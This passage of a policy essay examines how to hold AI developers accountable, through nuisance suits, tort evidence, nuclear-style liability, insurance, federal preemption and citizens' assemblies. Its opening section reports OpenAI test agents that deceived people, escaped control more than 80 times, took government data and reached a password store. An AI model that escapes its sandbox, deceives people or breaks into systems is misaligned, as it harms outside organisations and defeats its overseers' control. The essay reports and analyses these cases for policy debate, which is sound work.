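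He also argues that the attack should not have surprised anyone at OpenAI. According to the California Attorney General's complaint, the company knew that its models could find unknown flaws in computer networks and often deceived people to complete a task. OpenAI removed the models' safeguards for testing anyway, then ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped.

OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists some of the incidents in the complaint. They involved RubyGems, a code library that many programmers use, and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. Agents also took data from Australian government websites and, in one case, gained administrator access to the system that stores OpenAI's passwords.

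How much these incidents help Bonta depends on when OpenAI learned of them. If staff learned of an escape in June, the July attack was easier to foresee. An escape they discovered in September isn't evidence of that, but it suggests the danger is continuing, which matters for the nuisance claim. The figure of 80 also doesn't measure how serious the incidents were, since opening a forbidden web page and stealing passwords might each count as one incident.

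OpenAI objects that the state has singled it out. It also says, according to Boone, that it has published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from their instructions. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofits ask for an injunction against OpenAI as well as Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. Unlike Bonta, they must show that they lost money or property, because the Unfair Competition Law requires this of private plaintiffs.

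Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to end the danger, give up its profits from the practices he objects to, and pay $2,500 for each violation. The penalty could vary widely depending on how the court counts violations. If each of the 80 losses of control were one violation, OpenAI would owe $200,000. But the court could also count misleading statements. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for its marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations.

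The suit may be useful even if the state never collects any money. Bonta says that when he subpoenaed OpenAI in September, he got little more than public information, blog posts and redacted documents. In a lawsuit he can ask a judge to order the company to hand over its records, and can question its managers under oath. A central question in the case is whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, which the agreed scope of METR's investigation left out.

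### Stopping a danger before it does damage

A negligence suit normally requires an injury, but a public official who sues over a nuisance can ask a court to end a dangerous condition before it hurts anyone, such as explosives stored beside a row of houses. This makes nuisance law attractive for an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, which injured nobody.

A public nuisance claim needs no new statute. The main Californian example is lead paint, which companies had promoted decades earlier for use inside homes, where no law declared it illegal. In *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products Co* (2017), as summarised by Justia, the appeals court ruled that a court could still call the paint a public nuisance. The trial judge had ordered three companies to pay $1.15 billion into a fund for removing the hazard in ten areas of the state. The appeals court upheld most of the decision but told the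 judge to recalculate the sum, leaving out homes built after 1950.

Courts in Illinois, Missouri, New Jersey and Rhode Island had rejected similar claims, some because the companies no longer controlled the paint once they had sold it. OpenAI would struggle to make that argument in any state, because it was running the agents itself. It could better argue that breaking into one company's computers is a private wrong, since in the Rhode Island court's view a public nuisance must interfere with something the public shares, such as air or water. Bonta answers that anything connected to the internet is at risk, and California defines nuisance more broadly than Rhode Island does.

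An inspector can find lead paint on a wall, and everybody agrees on how to remove it, but neither is true of the danger from AI. To end the danger from OpenAI's tests, a judge might have to do a regulator's job without a technical staff, deciding how much monitoring is enough for a model that nobody has built yet.

The paint case was also slow. Santa Clara County sued in 2000, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. A judge can issue a temporary order within months, but only after weighing how likely the state is to win and how much harm each side would suffer in the meantime.

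### Chatbots and the people they harm

Courts have more experience with chatbots that allegedly harmed their users. The most important ruling so far came in May 2025, in the case of the teenager who killed himself after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. According to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?*, a federal judge in Florida held that the app was a product when the alleged defect was in its design, not in the ideas it expressed. A family could therefore sue because the app failed to check users' ages, for example, but might not be able to sue over an opinion the chatbot gave.

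The judge was also not prepared to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the US Constitution, according to the National Law Review. A trial court made this ruling early in the case, so other courts are free to disagree. Character.AI and its co-defendant, Google, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court will review the ruling.

OpenAI has described ChatGPT in court as a "software based service". If judges accept that, claims based on product law will fail, according to the National Law Review. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* argues that the right to free speech covers what chatbots write, which would defeat most claims, including those for negligence. Causation is also difficult to prove, because many things contribute to a suicide. When a woman sued on behalf of a victim of the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI replied that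 it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

State governments have found a way round some of these obstacles. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia all sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Their main charge, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), is that the company called its products safe when they were not. Under laws against deception, a state can usually penalise the false promise without proving that a chatbot caused a particular death. But a company can reduce its risk of being penalised by promising less, without making its product any safer. Iowa also has a separate claim over how OpenAI tests its agents.

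Florida had already sued OpenAI in June, and it named Sam Altman as a defendant too. The state wants up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Making an executive personally liable would do little to compensate the victims of a catastrophe, since no individual could pay for the damage. But it might still change decisions, because an executive may worry more about losing their own money than shareholders' money.

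Character.AI's bankruptcy shows that a developer may not have enough money to pay the claims against it. The company, once worth more than $1 billion, declared bankruptcy in October 2026 after facing lawsuits over the deaths of young users, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Futurism, 2026). In early December it announced that a buyer had bid just over $32 million for its platform, subject to court approval. Suppose twenty families each had a valid claim for $5 million. The sale price would cover less than a third of the total, even if no other creditor took a share. Other claimants could include Kentucky, which has asked for penalties and the company's profits, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*.

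The lawsuits may not have caused the bankruptcy. The example also involves individual deaths, which are far smaller in scale than the catastrophes that make the judgment-proof problem so serious for frontier developers.

### What doctors and drivers do when they can be sued

Medicine offers unusually good evidence on deterrence because injuries are common and American states change their liability rules at different times. In *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (2022), Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black studied five states that capped damages for pain and suffering between 2003 and 2005. They compared trends in avoidable hospital problems, such as objects left inside patients after surgery, with trends in states that had not changed their law. Safety gradually worsened in the five states after the caps took effect.

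Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber got a less encouraging result in *Defensive Medicine* (2019). American soldiers can't sue over careless treatment in a military hospital, but their families can. To separate the effect of the law from other differences between the two groups, Frakes and Gruber also studied military hospital closures, which forced patients to go to civilian hospitals, where everyone can sue. They found suggestive evidence that immunity from lawsuits cut spending on hospital care by about 5 per cent with no measurable harm to patients, which suggests that some of what doctors do for fear of being sued doesn't help patients.

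These findings are compatible, because lawsuits could prevent some surgical errors and also lead to pointless tests. But the wider literature is closer to the second study. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality*, by Michelle Mello and colleagues (2020), reviewed 37 studies, most of which found no link between the risk of being sued and the quality of care.

One likely reason is that careless doctors seldom face a claim. *Relation between Malpractice Claims and Adverse Events Due to Negligence* (Russell Localio and colleagues, 1991) compared about 30,000 New York hospital records from 1984 with malpractice claims, and estimated that fewer than 2 per cent of negligent injuries led to a claim. Insurance further weakens the incentive to be careful. A surgeon's premium usually depends more on specialty and location than on personal record, so a careful surgeon may pay the same as a careless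 one.

Like doctors, AI developers know far more than the people they harm about what went wrong. Stanciuc notes that OpenAI has had to warn dozens of organisations that its agents entered their systems, and some might never have found out otherwise. But a surgeon who loses a lawsuit changes only their own work, whereas a developer can change a model for all its users in a day. One successful claim could therefore do more good in AI than in medicine.

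The evidence on drivers is just as divided. From the 1970s, some American states adopted "no-fault" laws, under which drivers claim for injuries from their own insurer and have less right to sue each other. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia, 2004) compared all fifty states from 1970 to 1998 and found that no-fault laws increased road deaths by up to about 10 per cent. It also found that deaths rose when more drivers had insurance. David Loughran's 2001 study for the research organisation RAND found no significant effect of no-fault laws on fatal accidents.

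Drivers also have a reason to be careful apart from the law, because a crash can kill them too. That could explain why the effect of liability is hard to find. OpenAI's engineers were in no danger from the attack on Hugging Face. People who don't share the risk they create have less reason to be careful without liability, so studies of drivers may understate what liability could achieve in AI.

### Nuclear power

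Nuclear accidents resemble the disasters that people fear from AI in that they are rare and huge, and most of the victims have no relationship with the company responsible. Since 1957, the Price-Anderson Act has required nuclear operators in the United States to carry insurance and has limited how much the industry pays for an accident.

The owner of a large reactor must buy $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every reactor owner in the country must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, spread over several years. With more than 90 reactors, the insurance and contributions together come to about $16 billion. The industry owes nothing above that, but Congress has promised to consider what else to do for victims. In return for the limit, owners must give up some defences after a serious accident, including the argument that they were careful.

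The worst accident at an American nuclear power plant, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, cost insurers about $71 million in claims and legal expenses. Cleaning up the site cost around $1 billion, and the owner lost a reactor that had been running commercially for about three months. The owner's losses were more than ten times what the public received, which would have given it a strong reason to avoid such an accident even if nobody could sue. By contrast, an AI developer doesn't automatically lose its model when an agent attacks somebody else's computers. OpenAI paused some of its training and then resumed it.

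Liability did not prevent the nuclear disaster at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. Japanese law made nuclear operators strictly liable, with no upper limit, and required cover of ¥120 billion for each site. A liability rule for AI could hardly be stricter. In 2008, staff at the Tokyo Electric Power Company estimated that a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres could hit the plant, which the company had prepared for waves of about 6 metres. Managers asked for more study and didn't build higher defences. A tsunami of roughly the estimated height struck in March 2011, and three reactors melted down.

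By 2016 the Japanese government put the cost of the Fukushima nuclear accident at ¥21.5 trillion, then about $190 billion. That was about 180 times the compulsory cover and more than ten times the American liability limit. Tepco, the plant's operator, couldn't pay, and the state took control of it. Its liability was legally unlimited, but it could lose only what it owned. The private insurance policies also excluded earthquakes and tsunamis, which a government scheme covered instead, so no private insurer stood to lose money if the sea wall was too low.

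Fukushima shows that strict and unlimited liability can fail to make a company take a fairly obvious precaution, even when its own staff have described the danger. But one accident can't show that liability never works, because nobody can count the accidents that liability prevented at other plants. Nuclear plants have permanent government inspectors, so a good safety record in the United States can't be credited to Price-Anderson alone.

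### When an insurer makes a company safer

A company insured against losses has less reason to avoid them, a problem economists call moral hazard. But the insurer then has money at stake, so it may inspect the company, require precautions or charge more for carelessness. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) tries to identify when the insurer's efforts outweigh the moral hazard. Cristian Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which stands to gain if AI companies buy more insurance, though it didn't fund the research.

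Suppose a developer has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a $20 billion accident, and a safeguard costing $60 million a year would halve that chance. An insurer charges a quarter more than the loss it expects, so full cover costs $250 million a year without the safeguard and should cost $125 million with it. The table shows how much the safeguard saves the developer each year, before subtracting the safeguard's own cost.

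| | Developer worth $50 billion | Developer worth $2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $100 million | $10 million |
| Insurance at the same price for everyone | Nothing | Nothing |
| Insurance that is cheaper with the safeguard | $125 million | $125 million |

Without insurance, only the large developer buys the safeguard, because the small one would go bankrupt long before it had paid for the accident. Insurance at a flat price makes things worse, because neither developer then has a financial reason to buy the safeguard. If the price reflects the risk, both buy the safeguard. This works only if the insurer can tell whether a developer has the safeguard and how much it reduces the risk.

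Insurers have sometimes helped make the activities they cover safer. In the 1980s American anaesthetists persuaded insurers to open their files of settled malpractice claims. Researchers found that many patients had died or suffered brain damage because nobody noticed in time that they weren't getting enough oxygen. The profession adopted monitoring standards, and some insurers charged less to doctors who followed them. Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman's *Buying Data from Consumers* (2021) examines a large American car insurer that offered discounts to people who let it record their driving. The paper reports that drivers who accepted became about 30 per cent safer while the insurer was recording them.

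Insurers fail too. Trout cites critics who have found that insurers charge too little to win customers, and encourage companies to comply superficially or hide information to avoid liability. After a data breach, lawyers impose secrecy that makes it harder for anyone, including insurers, to learn which cybersecurity precautions work.

Trout expects insurance to add little for small risks and for harm to a product's own buyers, because customers already punish a company that hurts them. It has more to offer for large accidents that hit outsiders. But he doesn't expect the market to provide that on its own, and recommends that governments require a particular kind of cover:

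- A single specialised insurer would cover the few largest developers, so that it couldn't lose business to a rival that asked fewer questions.
- It would ideally be a mutual, an insurer that its customers own, so that each developer would help pay for the others' accidents.
- It would cover catastrophes and leave routine claims to ordinary insurers.
- Developers couldn't meet the requirement with a pure captive, an insurance company that a developer sets up to insure only itself.

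American reactor owners already jointly own a mutual that insures their plants against damage and takes account of the industry's own inspection ratings. Because they share losses, each owner has a reason to worry about the worst-run plant in the country. A similar mutual of AI developers would give Anthropic and Google the same reason to worry about OpenAI's monitoring. But the developers would also control the insurer, and they might all prefer not to inspect one another too closely.

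### What cover AI companies can get

Many insurers have been moving away from covering AI. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard wording to ordinary business liability policies that excludes harm from generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code). *Insurers retreat from AI cover as risk of multibillion-dollar claims mounts* (Financial Times, 2025) reported that W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, had proposed excluding almost any claim that involved AI. But some specialists do offer AI cover. Armilla, a start-up that works with insurers at Lloyd's of London, offers policies that pay when a chatbot or other AI tool performs badly.

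The largest developers need far more cover than these policies provide. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million in cover for new AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy said the true figure was much lower. Even $300 million is less than a third of the $1 billion in damage that many of the proposed laws use as a threshold for catastrophe.

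Insurers can cope with a single large loss, such as a factory fire, by spreading it over thousands of customers who haven't had one. They are more afraid of a fault in a popular AI model that harms thousands of businesses on the same day, because all of them would claim at once. Even compulsory insurance would therefore need a limit, above which the government or the victims would bear the loss.

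An AI version of the Price-Anderson nuclear liability scheme might make developers strictly liable for up to $20 billion per accident. Each would buy $1 billion of private cover, and if an accident cost more, all the frontier developers would share the next $19 billion. Victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness to be paid, and a start-up that couldn't afford the cover couldn't train a frontier model. But with only five developers, each would owe $3.8 billion after one accident, compared with $166 million per reactor under the nuclear scheme. A single bad year could bankrupt the financially weaker developers, and the others would then have to pay their share or leave victims short.

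Compulsory cover would also turn the insurer into a licensing authority, because a developer couldn't legally build a model that the insurer refused to cover. People who distrust government agencies might prefer an insurer, since it loses money when it approves a dangerous model and gives up premiums when it refuses a safe one. But the insurer would face the same unclear test results as an agency, and its incentive to judge them well would cover only losses up to the limit. In a $1 trillion catastrophe, the scheme would pay 2 per cent of the damage, so an insurer that cared only about money would have no reason to prefer a model that might do $20 billion of damage to one that might do $1 trillion.

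Setting a price would be difficult too. In 1990, Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated that the limit on nuclear liability was worth about $22 million a year to each American reactor. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes reworked the calculation in 1998 and got about $2.3 million. Engineers had been studying reactor accidents for decades by then, and nobody has comparable knowledge of frontier models. An insurer could still charge more to a developer that didn't monitor its tests, since it only needs to know that this is riskier. The premium would reward monitoring even if it didn't accurately measure the danger.

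### Harms with almost no record

The studies of doctors and drivers work because thousands of people are injured in hospitals and on roads every year. Nobody could run such a study on AI catastrophes. Suppose strict liability halves the yearly chance that a developer causes one, from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, and we compare five developers under the rule with five without it. After ten years, there is still a 47 per cent chance that neither group has had a catastrophe. To expect even 30 disasters in one group and 15 in the other, we would have to follow both groups for 600 years and let most of those disasters happen.

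The evidence from other industries supports using liability mainly to prevent harms that are common and that companies can afford to compensate, such as agents that break into small businesses or chatbots that give dangerous medical advice. Even there the effect is uncertain, and it depends on victims finding out who hurt them. Anyone who claims that liability also prevents catastrophes has to assume that the precautions it encourages against ordinary accidents work against the largest ones too.

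Measures that prevent small accidents sometimes prevent disasters too, as with monitoring AI agents during tests, but not always. In March 2005 an explosion at the oil company BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. An independent panel under the former US secretary of state James Baker reported in 2007 that BP had tracked personal injuries such as falls and had taken the improving figures as a sign that the plant was also safe from explosions, although measures that prevent falls do very little to stop a tower from overfilling with fuel.

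Even with better data, an AI developer could mistake a fall in incidents for evidence that its models are safer. If courts made it pay for every break-in, it might isolate its test agents from the internet more thoroughly, and incidents might fall to almost nothing. This would help companies like Hugging Face, but it wouldn't show whether the next model had stopped trying to get out.

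## Who should judge the developers

Somebody has to judge from a developer's record whether its models are getting safer or its test environments are just getting harder to escape. The public as a whole can't question a company, so public accountability means accountability to whoever judges on the public's behalf. People who want developers to be accountable disagree about who that should be.

Senators and witnesses disagreed about who should judge AI developers at a US Senate subcommittee hearing on 16 May 2023, where Sam Altman and Gary Marcus testified. Altman proposed a federal agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. Marcus also wanted an agency. Josh Hawley replied that companies usually end up controlling the agencies meant to watch them, and suggested letting injured people sue instead. Altman thought they already could,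 and Marcus objected that lawsuits could be even slower than Congress.

### Three years later

Congress has created neither the agency nor a new right to sue, so Hawley's prediction about capture remains untested. The Character.AI lawsuit over a teenager's death took fifteen months from filing to settlement, and Congress passed no law on frontier models in that time, so Marcus was wrong about Congress. But courts do lag behind the technology, as Marcus said, since none has yet made a developer pay for harm done by its AI agents.

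Federal officials have intervened without a law written for the purpose. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation writes in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria". LawAI criticises one such intervention because officials used powers not designed for AI and gave the company no due process. Hawley had worried about officials who were too friendly to companies. Officials who can stop a model without publishing a standard pose a different danger, because a company can't tell what it must do to satisfy them and the public can't tell whether they acted on evidence or on a grudge.

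The candidates for the job have different strengths.

| Who judges | Expertise | Speed | Independence | Democratic authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courts and juries | Little at first, but they can compel evidence | Months for a temporary order, often years for a verdict | Strong, though a rich defendant can hire more experts | They apply laws that legislatures and earlier courts made |
| A federal agency | Potentially high, if it can hire specialists | Days in an emergency | Exposed to the White House and to lobbying | Congress gives it its powers |
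| State governments | Few specialists | Months to pass a law | Exposed to lobbying and federal pressure | Strong, but only within the state |
| Private auditors | High | Fast if they work inside the company | Weak if the company picks and pays them | None of their own |
| The company's staff | The highest | Immediate | Weak, because they depend on the company for pay and shares | None |
| Voters | The lowest | Every two years for Congress | Strong, though advertising can sway them | The strongest |

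One reason to divide the work of judging developers is that staff know the most but have the least authority, while the opposite is true of voters. Under ARI's proposal, private examiners could eventually help check whether a company follows its own safety framework, but only the government would judge whether the framework is good enough. METR had no mandate to judge whether OpenAI's framework was good enough.

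ARI would start with government examiners alone, because it thinks no healthy market of private ones exists yet. If one develops, two private firms would eventually examine each type of risk, one chosen by the company and the other by the government. A marked difference between their findings would trigger a review. This is a clever check on a lenient auditor, but it would miss flaws in tests that both firms use.

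The FRONTIER Act relies more on private auditors, and would protect licensed ones from lawsuits if a model they had assessed caused a catastrophe. A victim could sue only over death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. Without some protection, few firms might accept work that could expose them to billions of dollars in claims. But an auditor that was only careless would risk little except losing its licence. ARI would accept limited protection while government examiners are checking the same risks, and would reduce it once the public depends mainly on the private firms.

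### One rule or many

The debate over preemption, or whether federal law should displace state AI laws, is partly about who should judge developers. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a larger bill, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. President Trump then called for "one Federal Standard" instead of fifty state standards, according to Jung (2026) in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*.

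In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that in July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, proposed a statement that federal law already overrides laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, answered that neither the president nor the FTC can cancel a state law. EPIC has a strong case against the order, since a president can't repeal a state's statute by decree. The FTC's theory is harder to dismiss because federal law does override state laws that conflict with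 it, but a court would have to find that conflict.

Federal pressure may work even if it would fail in court. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's law, and in May 2026 the state replaced it with a weaker one before any judge had ruled. The lawsuits may not have been the reason, because Colorado's politicians had been arguing over the law since they passed it. But ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that other states were regulating AI more and more.

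Congress can override state laws, and the bills before it differ in how much state law they would override. A draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June would preempt state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Twelve days later, more than 200 state legislators, split almost evenly between the parties, asked Congress to drop the preemption (Axios, *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan*, 2026). A Senate draft in September would both impose a duty of care on developers and override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

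*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, is narrower. The text Trahan's office published would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in outside auditing, incident reporting, and disclosure about catastrophic risk. The word "new" might let a state argue that its existing law survives, but the office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as the clause's targets.

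The bill would still let states enforce general laws that don't single out AI developers, so California could continue its nuisance suit against OpenAI. States could also protect children from chatbots. A state could apparently make developers strictly liable for catastrophes, because liability isn't one of the three areas. But it could not require a licence to train a frontier model, since the auditing clause covers any approval that a developer would need for safety reasons.

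Obernolte's office says in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* that a national standard would prevent a patchwork of state rules. That patchwork isn't much of a burden now, because the three state laws are similar and a company that reports every incident within 72 hours will usually meet all of their ordinary deadlines. It could become a burden if ten states each demanded their own audit. Supporters of a single national rule also have a democratic argument. Because a developer sells the same model everywhere, the strictest state can end up setting the rule for the whole country, even though people in other states can't vote out its legislature.

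People who want many enforcers worry that a single one could fail. Suppose an enforcer has a 30 per cent chance of ignoring a real danger because the industry has won it over, and a 5 per cent chance of bringing a damaging case against a company that did nothing wrong. With five such enforcers acting independently, the chance that all ignore the danger falls to about 0.2 per cent, but the chance that at least one brings an unjustified case rises to about 23 per cent. In practice the same companies lobby everywhere, so five enforcers offer less protection than this. People who mainly fear catastrophe will still want several enforcers, but those who mainly fear losing useful technology may not.

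Congress could write one rule and let many officials enforce it. The FRONTIER Act partly does this by letting state attorneys general receive companies' reports and sue for up to $1 million per violation per day. Under the section on independent verification, however, a state's lawsuit must stop if the US Attorney General sues over the same violations. It can resume only if the federal case ends without a binding decision on the merits. A federal official friendly to a company might block the states by suing first and then settling for very little.

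In November Trahan proposed "floor preemption", which would displace weaker state laws and let stricter ones stand. ARI's version is even milder, because a company that obeyed the federal rule would also satisfy a state rule on the same conduct if the federal rule protected people at least as well. Under either proposal, someone has to compare the laws. If a federal law required reports within 15 days and included near-misses, while a state law required them within 72 hours but only for injuries, neither would clearly be stricter. Comparing them clause by clause would keep the state's deadline and the federal definition of what must be reported, which is probably the safest result but also the most like a patchwork.

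As of early December 2026, no federal statute displaces the state frontier laws. The FRONTIER Act will lapse when this Congress ends in January unless it passes first, and Democrats will then control both chambers, as Smith (2026) notes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*. Democratic control makes a federal minimum standard more likely than a ban on stricter state laws. But Trump could veto such a standard, and Democrats would need many Republican votes to override him.

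### Why a sincere chief executive isn't enough

Dave Karpf doesn't think the companies should be the judges, even if their leaders mean well. In September he argued that Dario Amodei's worry about AI is genuine but clearly secondary to his commercial ambitions, because Amodei isn't worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public. Karpf also thinks that all of Amodei's proposals happen to benefit Anthropic, and that Anthropic could revise them whenever they became inconvenient.

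Karpf's best example is Amodei's plan for evaluators who work inside each company. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that governments place inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are required by law and backed by the threat of large fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and expects an evaluator who earns a fifth as much as the people at the next desk to apply for one of their jobs eventually. If the evaluators earn as much as Anthropic's staff, he expects the money to come from the company's investors.

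The argument about legal force is convincing, and by November Amodei was himself asking for a law that would require embedded evaluators. The argument about pay also counts against government inspectors, which Karpf doesn't intend. Most federal salaries are capped below $200,000. ARI suggests using the special pay rules of a national laboratory, which would narrow the pay gap but not close it. Legal force doesn't guarantee that inspectors will be firm. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve admitted that its supervisors had found weaknesses at the bank but had not made it fix them quickly enough.

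Many of the companies' employees also want someone else to act. Their open letter of 28 July, *Pacing the Frontier*, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. It doesn't call for a pause, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the signers disagree among themselves. They agree that AI may soon automate much of AI research, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures by 2 August, including Amodei's, Jack Clark's and that of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

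The letter leaves open who would decide when to use these tools. It also shows why staff can't be the judges. Of the 1,134 people who signed on the first day, 267 did so anonymously, according to a copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*. We don't know their reasons, but nearly a quarter preferred not to put their names to a mild request that some of their bosses had signed. Employees also can't order a company to do anything, though they can embarrass it, as nearly a thousand at Google and OpenAI tried to do when they urged their employers to resist military pressure to loosen limits on AI (TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*).

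In September the lead lawmakers behind the three state laws wrote their own letter, which the New York State Assembly (2026) published. They asked the companies to agree on a shared framework for pacing, and said that such coordination was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. The companies' staff had asked the government to act, but the legislators had a reason to ask the companies instead, since no state can bind developers in other countries or negotiate with China. Their request still depends on the voluntary restraint that Karpf distrusts.

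### What people tell pollsters

Americans generally want more regulation of AI. In an early 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 65 per cent of respondents said the government had done too little to regulate it. Among Democrats the figure was 77 per cent, and among Republicans it was 53 per cent (Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). The Hugging Face attack can't explain the result, because it happened after the survey.

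Many Americans want AI regulated but have little trust in the government to do it well. When the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024, 58 per cent worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21 per cent worried more that it would go too far. But 62 per cent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59 per cent had little or no confidence in companies to develop it responsibly.

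Answers about a particular law depend heavily on how the pollster describes it. Two polls about California's SB 1047 in 2024 got opposite results. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, told Californians that the bill would require safety tests and make developers liable if they caused catastrophic harm without taking appropriate precautions. In its July poll, 59 per cent supported the bill and 20 per cent opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, told people that it would create a new state agency, could cost small start-ups tens of millions of dollars in fines and might drive jobs out of California. In its poll, 28 per cent supported the bill and 46 per cent opposed it.

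Most respondents had probably never heard of SB 1047, so each poll mainly measured how people react to one side's case. The first still shows that most people want a company to pay if they hear that it skipped reasonable precautions and caused a catastrophe. That standard is close to ordinary negligence, so the result doesn't show that they would also support strict liability for a careful company.

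A condition in a poll question can also hide disagreement. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports that in October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and scientific consensus that it will be safe. In the Institute's own poll of 2,000 American adults, 64 per cent said that nobody should build superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or that nobody should ever build it, while 5 per cent wanted it as quickly as possible. The 64 per cent could include both people who expect that proof next year and people who think it will never come, and they would want very different laws.

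Elections are an even less precise measure. Smith notes that AI was rarely the main issue in the 2026 midterm campaign. A voter who chose a Democrat because of food prices also helped decide what happens to the FRONTIER Act.

### Asking people properly

Clark wanted companies to listen to the public's anxieties. A citizens' assembly is a better way to do that than a poll, which people answer in seconds without being able to ask questions. In Ireland, 99 randomly chosen citizens spent five weekends in 2016 and 2017 hearing doctors, lawyers and campaigners on abortion, then recommended a much more liberal law. In a 2018 referendum, 66 per cent of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban.

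In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the result, but it had no duty to follow the answers. It had also chosen the subject, so participants could say how a model should behave but not whether the company should build a more powerful one.

An assembly on AI risk would need the right to question developers. A hundred citizens could read OpenAI's and METR's reports on the Hugging Face attack, ask the responsible managers why nobody had switched on the monitoring, and list what they still wanted to know. A law could require the company to answer and require a regulator to penalise it if it refused. The citizens would then be a forum in Bovens's sense, though he doubted that such panels usually are. They would also think of questions that a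 specialist might miss, such as whether anyone had warned the other organisations that the agents entered. The main danger is that whoever picks the expert witnesses can steer the result, so companies and their critics should each choose some.

An assembly could say how much risk people should have to accept, which is not a technical matter, but it could not work out how likely a particular model is to cause a disaster. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 per cent to the risk of accidental death that people living near a plant already faced. Engineers could estimate whether a given reactor met that limit, but they could not have calculated that 0.1 per cent was the right one.

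A limit of this kind can sometimes settle a case even when the experts disagree. Evaluators put the chance that Heron, the invented model with unclear test results, would cause a catastrophe in its first year at 0.1 to 2 per cent. If the public would accept at most 1 chance in 100,000 (0.001 per cent), Heron fails on every estimate, so nobody has to decide which evaluator is right. With a limit of 1 per cent, the decision would depend on which evaluators the regulator believes.
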